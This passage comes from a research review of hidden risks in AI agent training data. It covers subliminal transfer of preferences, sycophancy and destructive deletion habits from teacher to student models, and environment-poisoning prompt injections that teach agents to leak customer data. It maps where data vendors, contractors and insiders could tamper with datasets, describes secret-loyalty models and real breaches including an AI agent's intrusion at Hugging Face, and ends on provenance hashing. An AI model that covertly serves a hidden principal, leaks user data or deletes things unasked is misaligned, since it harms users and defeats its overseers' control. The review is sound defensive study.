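A likely explanation is that training favors whatever change makes all the examples more probable at once. A model can learn 208 old names one by one, or it can shift toward writing as people did in the 1830s, which makes all the names more probable. A reviewer who approves examples one at a time won't see this, because the problem lies in what the examples have in common. Examples in agent datasets also have a lot in common. The 78 trajectories in LIMI, for instance, share one teacher, one command-line program and four human collaborators, though nobody has shown that this caused any harm.

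### Subliminal learning step by step

In the experiments above, a reader who saw the whole dataset could at least guess the common thread. Subliminal learning removes even that possibility. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. They told a teacher model that it loves a certain animal.
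2. They had the teacher continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned a student, which was a fresh copy of the same original model, on those answers. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.

They then asked the student about its favorite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best run with the student's standard instructions. In the original work, Cloud and colleagues raised a small GPT-4.1 model's preference for owls from 12% to over 60%.

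The instruction must have changed which numbers the teacher wrote, or the student would have had nothing to learn from. But nothing suggests that the numbers mean "wolf" to anyone else. Cloud and colleagues obtained the same effect with computer code and written reasoning, and passed on misalignment as well as preferences.

### Four accounts of the cause

Researchers disagree about why a student model that imitates number lists would develop a preference for wolves. Each explanation predicts that different teachers and training methods are risky.

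#### Shared starting parameters

Cloud and colleagues supported their own explanation with a theorem, which Madl (2026) summarizes in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. If the teacher and student started from the same parameters, a small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher or at right angles to that direction, never away.

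Madl's notation allows a short derivation for the simplest case, in which the student minimizes the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. On an input x, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, and the student's first update is d₀ ≈ E[JᵀJ]Δ, averaged over inputs. The overlap between this update and the teacher's change is therefore

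$$\Delta^{\top} d_0 \approx \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative whatever the inputs are, so the theorem holds even when they are noise. In one demonstration, a small teacher network learned to recognize handwritten digits. A student with the same starting parameters then trained only on random-noise images, learning to match extra teacher outputs that had played no part in the digit training. The student still recognized digits well above chance. However, the theorem covers only small training steps and doesn't determine how much of the trait a student picks up.

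This account predicts that the meaning of the data is irrelevant and that transfer fails between models with different starting parameters. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested the first prediction by adding random noise to a model's parameters and using the same altered model as teacher and student. If the effect depended on meaning, for example if a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have blurred that association and weakened the effect. Instead, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. The signal seems to travel through accidental quirks that the two copies share, although Hadley and Gultepe don't claim that quirks explain the whole effect.

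#### A steering vector

A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations (the values it computes internally) to shift its behavior in a particular way. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to match the teacher's numbers by acquiring nearly the same vector.

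With the vector removed from the teacher while it wrote numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. The trait still passed to the student when the teacher had the vector but not the instruction. In the trained student, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the preference.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer to the student. Across 16 animals, how strongly the vector alone could induce a preference in Qwen2.5-7B correlated at 0.75 with the preference the student later learned. The student learned no preference for the four animals where the vector had no effect. Transfer between unrelated models should fail because each model represents the same concept differently.

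Hadley and Gultepe's results conflict with part of this. Their students copied the vector when they had steered the teacher directly. When the teacher had a written instruction instead, the students' preferences were just as strong, but they showed no resemblance to the vector at any layer. The two teams extracted their vectors differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. But that difference doesn't as easily explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to train a steering vector on the instructed teachers' data. Blank and colleagues themselves say that the vector doesn't account for the whole effect.

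#### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in language models' probabilities. For an instruction s, a prompt p and a response r, they propose that

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \psi(p, r),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

Here ψ turns each training example into a vector, φ does the same for each instruction, and the brackets measure how closely the two vectors agree. Nearly every example agrees or disagrees slightly with any given instruction, even when the two are unrelated. A dataset with enough slight agreements can make the model behave as if someone had given it the instruction.

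Suppose each of 25,000 examples pushes the model one unit in a random direction and 0.02 units toward the trait. The random pushes mostly cancel, leaving about 158 units (the square root of 25,000). The pushes toward the trait all point the same way, so they add up to 500 units. Lecture notes from MIT describe the result as amplifying tendencies the model already had.

On this account, data can change a student model's behavior even when it doesn't come from a biased teacher and the student is unrelated to the model that selected it. Aden-Ali and colleagues chose subsets of ordinary preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. A subset containing no Spanish made students answer in Spanish, and such effects carried over to other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports similar results for more worrying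 traits. A model with one billion parameters selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000, and all the students trained on them were more sycophantic, or more misaligned, than students trained on a random subset.

Transfer between model families contradicts the idea that subliminal effects always need shared starting parameters. The findings may differ because the data differ. A list of numbers carries little except one model's quirks, while ordinary text contains many choices of wording and emphasis that affect every model in much the same way. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an online forum post, describes how normal-looking text passed favorable views of Catholicism, New York City and Stalin, among others, from one model family to another. Such choices of wording and emphasis would also explain why open-ended prompts passed on the hidden fondness best in the experiments by Draganov and colleagues.

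#### An artifact of low-rank training

Nief and colleagues give a more reassuring explanation. LoRA's rank setting limits how complex its add-on to the model can be. The trained student's preference for wolves was 1% at rank 2, peaked at 50.4% at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The preference disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of particular LoRA settings. Blank and colleagues also saw no effect from full fine-tuning in three models.

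Later experiments in the same setting weaken this conclusion. Nief and colleagues had compared the ranks at a single learning rate. With a learning rate tuned to each rank and 250,000 examples, the trait appeared at every rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew toward a million examples. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to increase the data needed for subliminal learning rather than prevent it. This still offers some reassurance to a developer who fully fine-tunes a model on a few hundred examples.

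| Account | Should it work between unrelated models? | Should it work with full fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting parameters | No | Yes |
| Steering vector (Blank and colleagues) | Hardly, if the data carries no meaning | Weakly at best |
| Many weak correlations (Aden-Ali and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA artifact (Nief and colleagues) | No clear prediction | No |

None of the four accounts fits every result, and the basic findings vary between laboratories. For example, Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe raised the same family's preference for the target animal to almost 100%. Madl thinks different traits and datasets use different routes, so several accounts can be right, each for different cases. For number lists, the evidence favors shared quirks of some kind. For ordinary text, only the weak-correlation account predicted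 transfer between model families.

### From stated preferences to actions

Almost all of this evidence concerns models' answers to questions. The studies of wolves, cats and owls measured answers about favorites, and Betley and colleagues also mostly scored answers. An agent's stated preferences may have little effect on how it uses its tools. Business training did affect Opus 4.7's conduct, at least in simulation, but Anthropic published no controlled comparison.

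In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) ran the most direct test of whether harmless-looking data can change an agent's actions. They fine-tuned a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, which gave it a habit of deleting. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as reading files and generating reports. A keyword filter removed every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool, leaving 64, 127 and 245 plans in three runs.

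The team trained a fresh copy of Llama on the surviving plans. They then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could choose a destructive tool or a milder one. They also built an environment in which the tools really ran and the agent could look around before acting. They trained two control students to separate the effect of the teacher's habit from other effects of the training. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with each deletion replaced by a reversible action.

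| Student | Destructive first choice, plan only (%) | Destructive first choice, tools running (%) | Episodes that ended with something destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Control, random tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Control, reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

In the plan-only test, even the student of the random-task teacher became more destructive, apparently because training on short plans taught it to commit to an action immediately. This effect nearly disappeared when the agents could investigate first. The deleting teacher's student still chose a destructive action first 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action control, and this gap is the best estimate of what it inherited from its teacher.

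The training sets averaged 145 plans and about 1,600 words, so they were smaller than LIMI in everything but the number of examples. Each plan had one step and no tool results, which makes the plans much simpler than real trajectories. It is unknown whether a habit would pass as easily through long recordings of an agent at work.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 35.5% is an average of three runs that gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. In larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate also rose, from below 7% to 33.1% and 22.8%. When Qwen students were trained on a Llama teacher's plans, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students became less destructive. A test of a different bad habit on realistic terminal tasks found it in only 2 of 26 cases, which Dang and colleagues accept could be chance.

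A developer would have had trouble noticing the problem. The student scored about as well as the original model on general knowledge and mathematics. It nearly always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion, so the habit appeared only where the instructions left the choice open. Encouragingly, when the team trained other teachers to be destructive only when a trigger was present, their students didn't inherit the behavior. Those teachers had learned the habit less firmly, however, so the experiment doesn't rule out a backdoor that passes subliminally.

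All of these students were trained with LoRA. With number lists, full fine-tuning requires much more data than LoRA. If the same is true for actions, a developer who uses full fine-tuning on a set this small may be safer, but nobody has tested this yet.

### Where the signal can be seen

After keyword filtering, Dang and colleagues had a language model check the remaining plans and flag any hint of deletion. This removed 1 plan out of 1,200, a deletion call that the keyword filter had missed. Student models trained on the rest were no safer, at 41.8%.

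A simple statistical test based on word counts did distinguish the deleting teacher's plans from the original model's without error, but the difference was in style. The deleting teacher wrote short plans that opened with a command. The control teachers did too, and their students stayed near the baseline once they could investigate. The deleting teacher's visible choices were even slightly more cautious than those of the reversible-action control.

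The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so some kinds of task were missing from the final set. These gaps may have passed on the habit even if every remaining example was clean. They can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models kept most of their data and still passed on the habit. Dang and colleagues could not locate the signal that transmitted it.

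Reading the data has worked little better with ordinary text. In the discussion under *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, its authors report asking Claude whether each of three datasets meant to teach concise answers was poisoned, and with what. Claude identified the hidden subject in one of them.

Madl's experiments suggest that where to look for a trait depends on how it passes from teacher to student. In the digit-recognition network, the angle between the student's first update and the change that gave the teacher its trait predicted almost perfectly, before training, which students would acquire the trait. This check requires the teacher's parameters as well as its outputs, and someone who buys a finished dataset will rarely have the parameters.

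A preference for a single word behaves differently. Madl removed a company's name from everything the student was trained to predict, but the preference still passed through words close to the name in the model's output vocabulary. The student's average probability for the name rose to 0.40, about 2,500 times its earlier value. No check before training was reliable. After training, a scan for words with unusually raised probabilities could find the preference, and an edit to the output vocabulary could remove it.

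The hardest case was sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user claims. Students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency when Madl excluded from training the words that signal agreement and correction. None of the four audits Madl tried detected it in either of two model families. An agent's habits are probably more like sycophancy than like a favorite word, since they also depend on the situation and no single word reveals them. For such traits, Madl recommends that developers control which teachers and training pipelines they rely on.

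Examining a model's internals can sometimes reveal what a dataset would teach it. Hadley and Gultepe ran subliminal number lists through the original model before any fine-tuning. The model's activations revealed nothing, but its gradients, the parameter changes that training on the data would call for, pointed partly toward the teacher's hidden preference. This worked on data from teachers with a steering vector. Another method, SALVE, searches for a written instruction with the same effect as the data, so that an auditor can read what the dataset teaches. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that SALVE detected sycophancy and misalignment in the selected preference pairs.

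Auditors can instead test the trained student, but they need to test for more than the teacher's own preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed a student's liking for 30 related options, such as colors or cities. In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's favorite. For example, a teacher that favored emerald could make its student fonder of green, so an auditor who checked only for emerald would underestimate the change.

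The result of a test can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. Under that same prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers about favorite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 0.9% when the prompt introduced it as Qwen. The training prompt had become an unintended trigger, so an audit using any other prompt could have missed the preference.

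## Who makes the data, and where can it be tampered with?

A trajectory has often passed through several companies before a model trains on it, and someone at any of them could have changed it. Most attack studies don't examine this supply chain. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, they most commonly assume that an attacker can slip examples into the training data without access to the model. How realistic this assumption is depends on who produces the data and who handles it afterwards.

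### From commission to training run

Suppose a laboratory wants 400 trajectories of an agent correcting billing errors. Its staff write a specification that lists the tasks, the tools and the criteria for good work. A data vendor recruits accountants, who guide a teacher model through the tasks in a copy of real accounting software. During these tasks, the teacher reads invoices, web pages and tool results. Reviewers or other models check the finished trajectories, and the vendor stores the ones that pass. An engineer at the laboratory chooses the final set, mixes it with other data and starts the training run.

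| Step | Who could alter the data | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Staff who write the tasks and criteria | Which habits the criteria will reward |
| Data vendor | Project managers, staff with database access | Which project serves which customer |
| Contractor | The person doing the task, or anyone using their account | The data format and what reviewers look for |
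| Tools and websites | The owner of a page or service that the teacher reads, or an intruder there | That a teacher will read it, and what text the teacher obeys |
| Teacher model | Its developer, or anyone who can edit its instructions | Which student will learn from it |
| Quality check | Reviewers, or whoever sets up the automatic judge | The rule for accepting a trajectory |
| Storage | Administrators, hosting companies, holders of a key that permits changes | Where the files are and how they are laid out |
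| Final mix | Engineers who select the data and run the training | Little that they don't already know |

Boisvert and colleagues assume only that an outside attacker understands how the agent's inputs are laid out and which actions its software accepts. The attacker needs to know the accepted actions because any other action produces an error, and training on it would teach the model to write useless commands. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or the details of the training run. Contractors learn the format on the job.

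Some people in the table could do harm without falsifying anything. The business training that Anthropic dropped after Claude Opus 4.7 had a sensible purpose but still contributed to dishonesty, so a malicious author could presumably write a harmful specification that looks just as sensible. A reviewer could tamper with the data by rejecting good trajectories, which would leave no false record to find. Aden-Ali and colleagues changed their student models' behavior just by choosing which ordinary examples to keep, though they selected thousands of examples and nobody has shown the same effect in a set of 400. The engineer who runs the training also controls the learning rate, which affects how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

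### The contractor business in 2026

AI labs buy much of their human-made data from vendors. Scale AI and Surge AI grew by hiring thousands of people to write good example answers for chatbots and grade the answers chatbots gave. Turing and Mercor both started out matching software engineers with employers. Mercor, founded in 2023, changed its business when AI developers began asking whether it could find professionals to produce training data.

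Mercor's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes plans to win Chinese model developers too. A corrupt employee or an intruder at one vendor could therefore reach the data of several competing laboratories. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network had more than five million experts. Only about 30,000 of them, or 0.6%, work in a typical week.

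Vendors also build the software environments where agents practice. Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. Whoever maintains one of these copies controls every tool result an agent receives in it.

Foody also expects ordinary companies to become customers. They would take a capable open model and train it further on data about their own work, with Mercor supplying the data and the tests. A small dataset probably has the most influence in this situation, because the model trains on it last. One firm may also both produce the examples and measure how well they worked.

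#### Hiring and review

The journalist Josh Dzieza reported on these workers for The Verge and New York Magazine, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) retells the story at length in Chinese. One worker, Katya (a pseudonym), answered a LinkedIn advertisement from a recruiter named Crossing Hurdles. The link led to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her over her webcam. When Mercor offered her work a few weeks later, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

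Katya joined several hundred people writing sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed checklists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. Managers called the customer only "the client", so Katya didn't know whose model she was training or for what. The project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. The introductory meeting for her next job began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract.

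This seems to be a common pattern. Longreads (2026) quotes the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whom four platforms hired and fired on seven projects between February and April 2026. The pay can be good. Katya's rate for copywriting was $45 an hour, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for lawyers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

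High turnover limits how many trajectories one contractor can supply. At four hours a task, a contractor finishes two a day, so someone in Katya's position could have completed four before the project stopped. Those four would be 1% of a set of 400 trajectories, which would be enough for a backdoor only if the lowest measured threshold applies. Supplying a hundred would take one person ten weeks of full-time work or require several people to act together. But a vendor that brings in strangers at 45 minutes' notice has little chance to get to know any of them.

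The entry checks, an interview and a background check, can establish that an applicant is a real accountant with no criminal record, but they reveal little about what the accountant will write. A reviewer has a better chance of noticing something wrong, but if the reviewer doesn't know the project's purpose either, they can only compare the work with the checklist.

The checklists need as much protection as the examples. In reinforcement learning, a model may grade each attempt against a checklist, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high grade. One altered criterion could then affect the grade of every attempt at that task, even though each trajectory accurately records what the agent did.

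#### Contractors who use a chatbot

A contractor on a deadline may have a chatbot write the answers without meaning any harm, and the answers may be perfectly good. But the chatbot then becomes an unrecorded teacher. If subliminal learning carries over to such data, the chatbot's quirks could pass to the student model, and a laboratory that had carefully chosen its official teacher would have no reason to look for them. Monitoring software may catch a contractor who pastes in text on the monitored computer, but the contractor can avoid this by using the chatbot on a second device.

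The vendors use AI heavily too. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. He doesn't break the figure down, but a customer who pays for human expertise can't assume that people did all the work.

### Web pages and tools that mislead the teacher

An attacker may not need access to the data. Boisvert and colleagues describe an attack they call environment poisoning, in which the attacker controls only a web page or tool that the teacher uses while recording trajectories. The attacker places a prompt injection there, which is text meant to make a model follow an outsider's instructions. If the teacher obeys, the trajectory shows an agent reading the text and then doing what the attacker wanted. A student trained on that trajectory learns to do the same.

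The team tested this on τ-Bench and WebArena, the shop and website benchmarks from their other experiments, and the planted behavior was again leaking user data. On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled the output of one tool, which poisoned 200 of the 4,000 trajectories.

The WebArena version followed an existing method for collecting web data without human help. Hundreds of Llama-3.1-70B agents, each assigned a different personality, explored websites for up to 40 steps. Every four steps, a separate copy of the model read a summary of an agent's actions and wrote a goal that would explain them. Another copy judged whether the trajectory made sense for that goal, and only highly rated trajectories went into the training set. The poisoned examples had to get past both of these copies. Of about 54,000 examples in the final set, 1,242 were poisoned.

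| | τ-Bench (Qwen-2.5-7B) | WebArena (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned examples | 5% | 2.3% |
| Attack success rate before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success rate after training | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success rate before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success rate after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

In the test, Boisvert and colleagues used the same injected text that had misled the teacher as the trigger for the student. They consider the objection that this might be ordinary prompt injection, and respond that the model obeyed the text 17% of the time before training and 100% of the time after. They attribute the increase to the poisoned trajectories.

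That reading may overstate the effect a little, because the baseline is a student with no fine-tuning rather than one trained on clean trajectories. On WebArena the untrained student could complete almost no tasks, and any training that made it better at using its tools might also have made it better at carrying out an injected instruction. A comparison with a cleanly trained student would show how much of the rise comes from the poison. On τ-Bench the jump is so large that I would be surprised if better tool use explained most of it.

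The attack also has practical limits. The researchers decided how often the teacher encountered the injected text, whereas a real attacker would have to control pages that the teacher happens to visit. On the open web, one site would appear in very few trajectories. But if a company records a few hundred trajectories with its own tools, the same ticketing system or search service may appear in every one. The attacker must also get the injected text in front of the trained agent again, which is easy for the owner of a tool that the agent uses every day.

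A check for task success would not have helped on τ-Bench, because an agent can leak a customer's details and still process the return correctly. The trained students also improved at their ordinary tasks, which would have given the developer a reason to keep the data.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 the hacking group TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI models. The code stole login credentials from the machines that ran it. Maintainers removed the code within hours, but developers download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026).

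Another group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to contain internal Slack messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. How Lapsus$ got the data was unclear, and Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim. Reports that the thieves also had customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed.

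A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI told WIRED that it was investigating but had not paused its contracts, according to AI Directory. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also reports an investigation at Anthropic and a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, counts at least seven class actions and lists biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers among the exposed material.

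Besides suing over the breach, plaintiffs allege that Mercor shared background checks with partners, passed data from its monitoring of contractors' computers to clients, and used recorded job interviews to train AI. They also allege that it trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative. If the last allegation is true, some customers don't know where their training data came from, even if nobody tampered with it.

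The screening and monitoring meant to ensure that contractors were trustworthy also created a collection of sensitive files worth stealing. Interview videos and biometric data could in principle help an impostor pass as an approved expert, although no one has reported an attempt to do this with Mercor's data.

### The Fireworks breach and Cursor's traces

The second breach involved stored trajectories directly. Fireworks AI runs and trains open models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials to read secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. On October 24, intruders broke into Fireworks' research machines through the company that hosted them and ran their own program there. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders gained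 access to datasets and other AI-related data.

One customer was Cursor, which makes a coding tool with a built-in agent. Cursor explains in *An update on our recent security incident* that it had given Fireworks a key to an online storage folder. The folder held coding-agent traces, Cursor's term for trajectories, mostly from 2025 and from users whose settings allowed training on them. An attacker obtained the key and copied data from the folder. The traces came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had not turned on privacy mode.

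A few of these traces still contained passwords or access keys. The attacker used them to get into other services that Cursor used, found more credentials there, and on October 29 used one of those to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's online marketplace. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

Long trajectories are especially prone to this kind of leak because agents open configuration files and print their contents, and the trajectory records everything the agent reads. Cursor has since extended its automatic secret scanning to more of its internal data.

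Two other Fireworks customers reported incidents. Notion, which makes workspace software, reports in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that the exposed data included transcripts of chats with its AI. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), someone used the vendor's valid credentials to take driver's license data from Uber, and Uber's alerts never went off. David adds that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three cases.

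### Theft is not alteration

Reading a file and changing it require different permissions. The key that leaked from Fireworks gave read-only access, so the attacker could copy Cursor's traces but not rewrite them. The tampering that followed affected a software extension, and LiteLLM, which contained malicious code, is a software library. Neither company has reported a changed training example.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the open models and datasets that developers download. The system reached some internal datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

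These incidents show that outsiders can reach stored agent data, but not that any of them has poisoned it. The attack studies in the earlier sections report poisoning only in experiments, so the evidence reviewed here includes no documented case of real-world poisoning of a small agent dataset.

That is only slightly reassuring, because early statements about what intruders reached have been unreliable. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' datasets, then reported some access a month later. At Notion, the data first reported as accessed turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that customer data might be affected too, and Notion then found chat transcripts in the dataset that Fireworks sent it. A subtle change to a dataset is harder to detect than a download, especially if the person who made the change used a valid account.

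The effects of poisoning may also appear long after the intrusion. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found that harmful content is often inserted in one part of a system and activated later in another. A company that investigates a misbehaving agent may not connect it with a file that someone edited months earlier.

The attackers' motives may also explain the empty record. Fireworks attributes its breach to a financially motivated group that resells stolen access to language models. Such a group can sell an access key the same day, while a poisoned dataset makes money only if a customer trains on it, deploys the agent and lets it encounter the trigger. A state or a competitor might be more patient. Stolen data would also help them, since a specification and a few hundred accepted trajectories contain most of the knowledge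 the table above lists as necessary.

*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks temporarily switched off self-service upload and download of training datasets, apparently as a precaution against further access. To rule out a change to an existing file, a customer still needs a trustworthy earlier copy or a signed record to compare it with.

### Insiders and secret loyalties

A laboratory's own engineers know the base model and the training settings, which an outsider would have to steal or guess. They can also train trial versions to find out which examples work best. In *Pick Your Poison*, a well-chosen pair of examples was enough for an attack to work. An insider could make such a change during routine work on the dataset.

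Insiders might also want to go beyond a backdoor and give a model a secret loyalty, so that it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organization, its principal, while appearing to work normally. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) credits Davidson and colleagues with identifying this as a distinct kind of attack. This matters because governments and AI developers increasingly use models for national security, policy and developing further models, where a hidden bias toward one party could be very valuable.

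A fully loyal model differs from a backdoored one in degree. It would act in many different circumstances instead of only in response to one cue, and its principal would not have to decide in advance what it should do. Narrow secret loyalties fall in between. The paper's experiments use test models deliberately built with narrow loyalties, the first that anyone has constructed, so the broad version is still hypothetical.

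A broad loyalty may also be harder to teach. If it behaves like the hidden fondness that Draganov and colleagues studied, its strength depends on the share of poisoned examples. An outside contractor with four trajectories would then achieve little, but an engineer who assembles the last few hundred examples before release could control a much larger share.

Ordinary controls work against a lone engineer, since a colleague can review each change. They work less well against the head of the company or someone else with authority over the reviewers. That person could get the reviewers to approve tampered data, so a dataset could be compromised even if every signature on it is genuine.

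### Models that write data for their successors

In most of the agent datasets described so far, a language model took the recorded actions. A hidden behavior in this teacher model could therefore corrupt the data in some of the ways an insider could, whether or not the model has anything like intent.

The evidence for accidental inheritance is moderately strong. Subliminal learning from number lists works best when two models share starting parameters, as a model and its successor often do. The deletion habit that Dang and colleagues passed on shows that student models can inherit ways of acting as well as preferences. Draganov and colleagues passed on a fondness for a country, which is perhaps the closest result to an inherited loyalty, but naming a favorite country is very different from secretly working for it. A loyalty that appears only under certain conditions may be harder to pass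 on, since the student models in Dang and colleagues' experiments did not inherit a habit that depended on a trigger.

A model might also pass on a loyalty deliberately. It would have to recognize that its output will train a successor, then write examples that carry the loyalty and get through review. The experiments on subliminal learning did not test this, because the teacher models were only doing the task they were given.

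## What can provenance records prove?

A provenance record can prove that a trajectory hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it, and in what order people worked on it. It can't prove that the trajectory was harmless when the key holder signed it. After a breach like the one at Fireworks, a customer with a good record could check within seconds whether an intruder had rewritten anything. The same check wouldn't reveal a problem if the customer had bought a trajectory that a dishonest contractor poisoned before signing.

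### Hashes, signatures, trees and logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a slight change to the file gives an unrelated one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A good hash function makes it impractical to construct a different file with the same hash, so 64 characters are enough to identify a trajectory of 150,000 tokens.

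A list of hashes offers no protection from an intruder who can also edit the list, unless the list has a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a file's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not whether that person stole the key or read the file.

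A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets one signature cover a whole dataset. Software hashes each trajectory, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains:

$$\text{parent} = H(\text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

Here H is the hash function and ∥ joins two strings. For 400 trajectories this takes nine rounds. A change to any trajectory changes every hash above it, including the root. The tree also lets a vendor prove that one trajectory belongs to the set without showing the other 399. The vendor gives the customer the trajectory and the neighboring hash at each level, at most nine hashes (288 bytes), and the customer recomputes the root.

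An append-only log preserves the order of events. Each new hash covers the new entry e_t and the hash before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, e_t)$$

Anyone who alters an old entry in a hash-chained log has to recompute every later hash. The log's owner can do that easily, and no one will detect the change unless someone outside, such as a customer or an auditor, has kept a copy of one of the hashes that were replaced.

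### A record for one trajectory

Suppose trajectory 212 in a set of 400 shows an agent correcting a billing error in a copy of real accounting software. A contractor guided the teacher model, a reviewer approved the result, and an engineer later removed an access key the agent printed. A thorough record could contain the following.

| Entry | Content | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Hash of the specification and its version number | Vendor's project manager |
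| Contributor | Pseudonym and public key | Vendor, after an identity check |
| Teacher model | Name, version and the instructions it received | Recording software, or the contractor |
| Tools | Version numbers and a hash of the installed software | Recording software |
| Environment snapshot | Hash of the accounting system at the start, and saved copies of every page the teacher read | Recording software |
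| Trajectory | Hash of the complete file | Recording software, with the contributor's signature |
| Review | Decision, checklist version and the hash of the file reviewed | Reviewer, who signs |
| Edit | Old hash, new hash and reason | Engineer, who signs |
| Release | Root of the tree over all 400 trajectories | Laboratory, which signs |

Entries in a provenance record are not equally reliable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works related to recording what agents do. It distinguishes between what the running software logged automatically, what someone inferred afterwards, and what the agent reported about itself, and it treats self-reports as the weakest.

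A vendor's software can log the teacher model's name when it calls the model itself, but if a contractor pastes in text from elsewhere, the log can record only what the contractor reports about its source. If the model is hosted, only the provider knows exactly which parameters produced the answer. With an open model, the record can include a hash of the parameters.

### Changes that the record exposes

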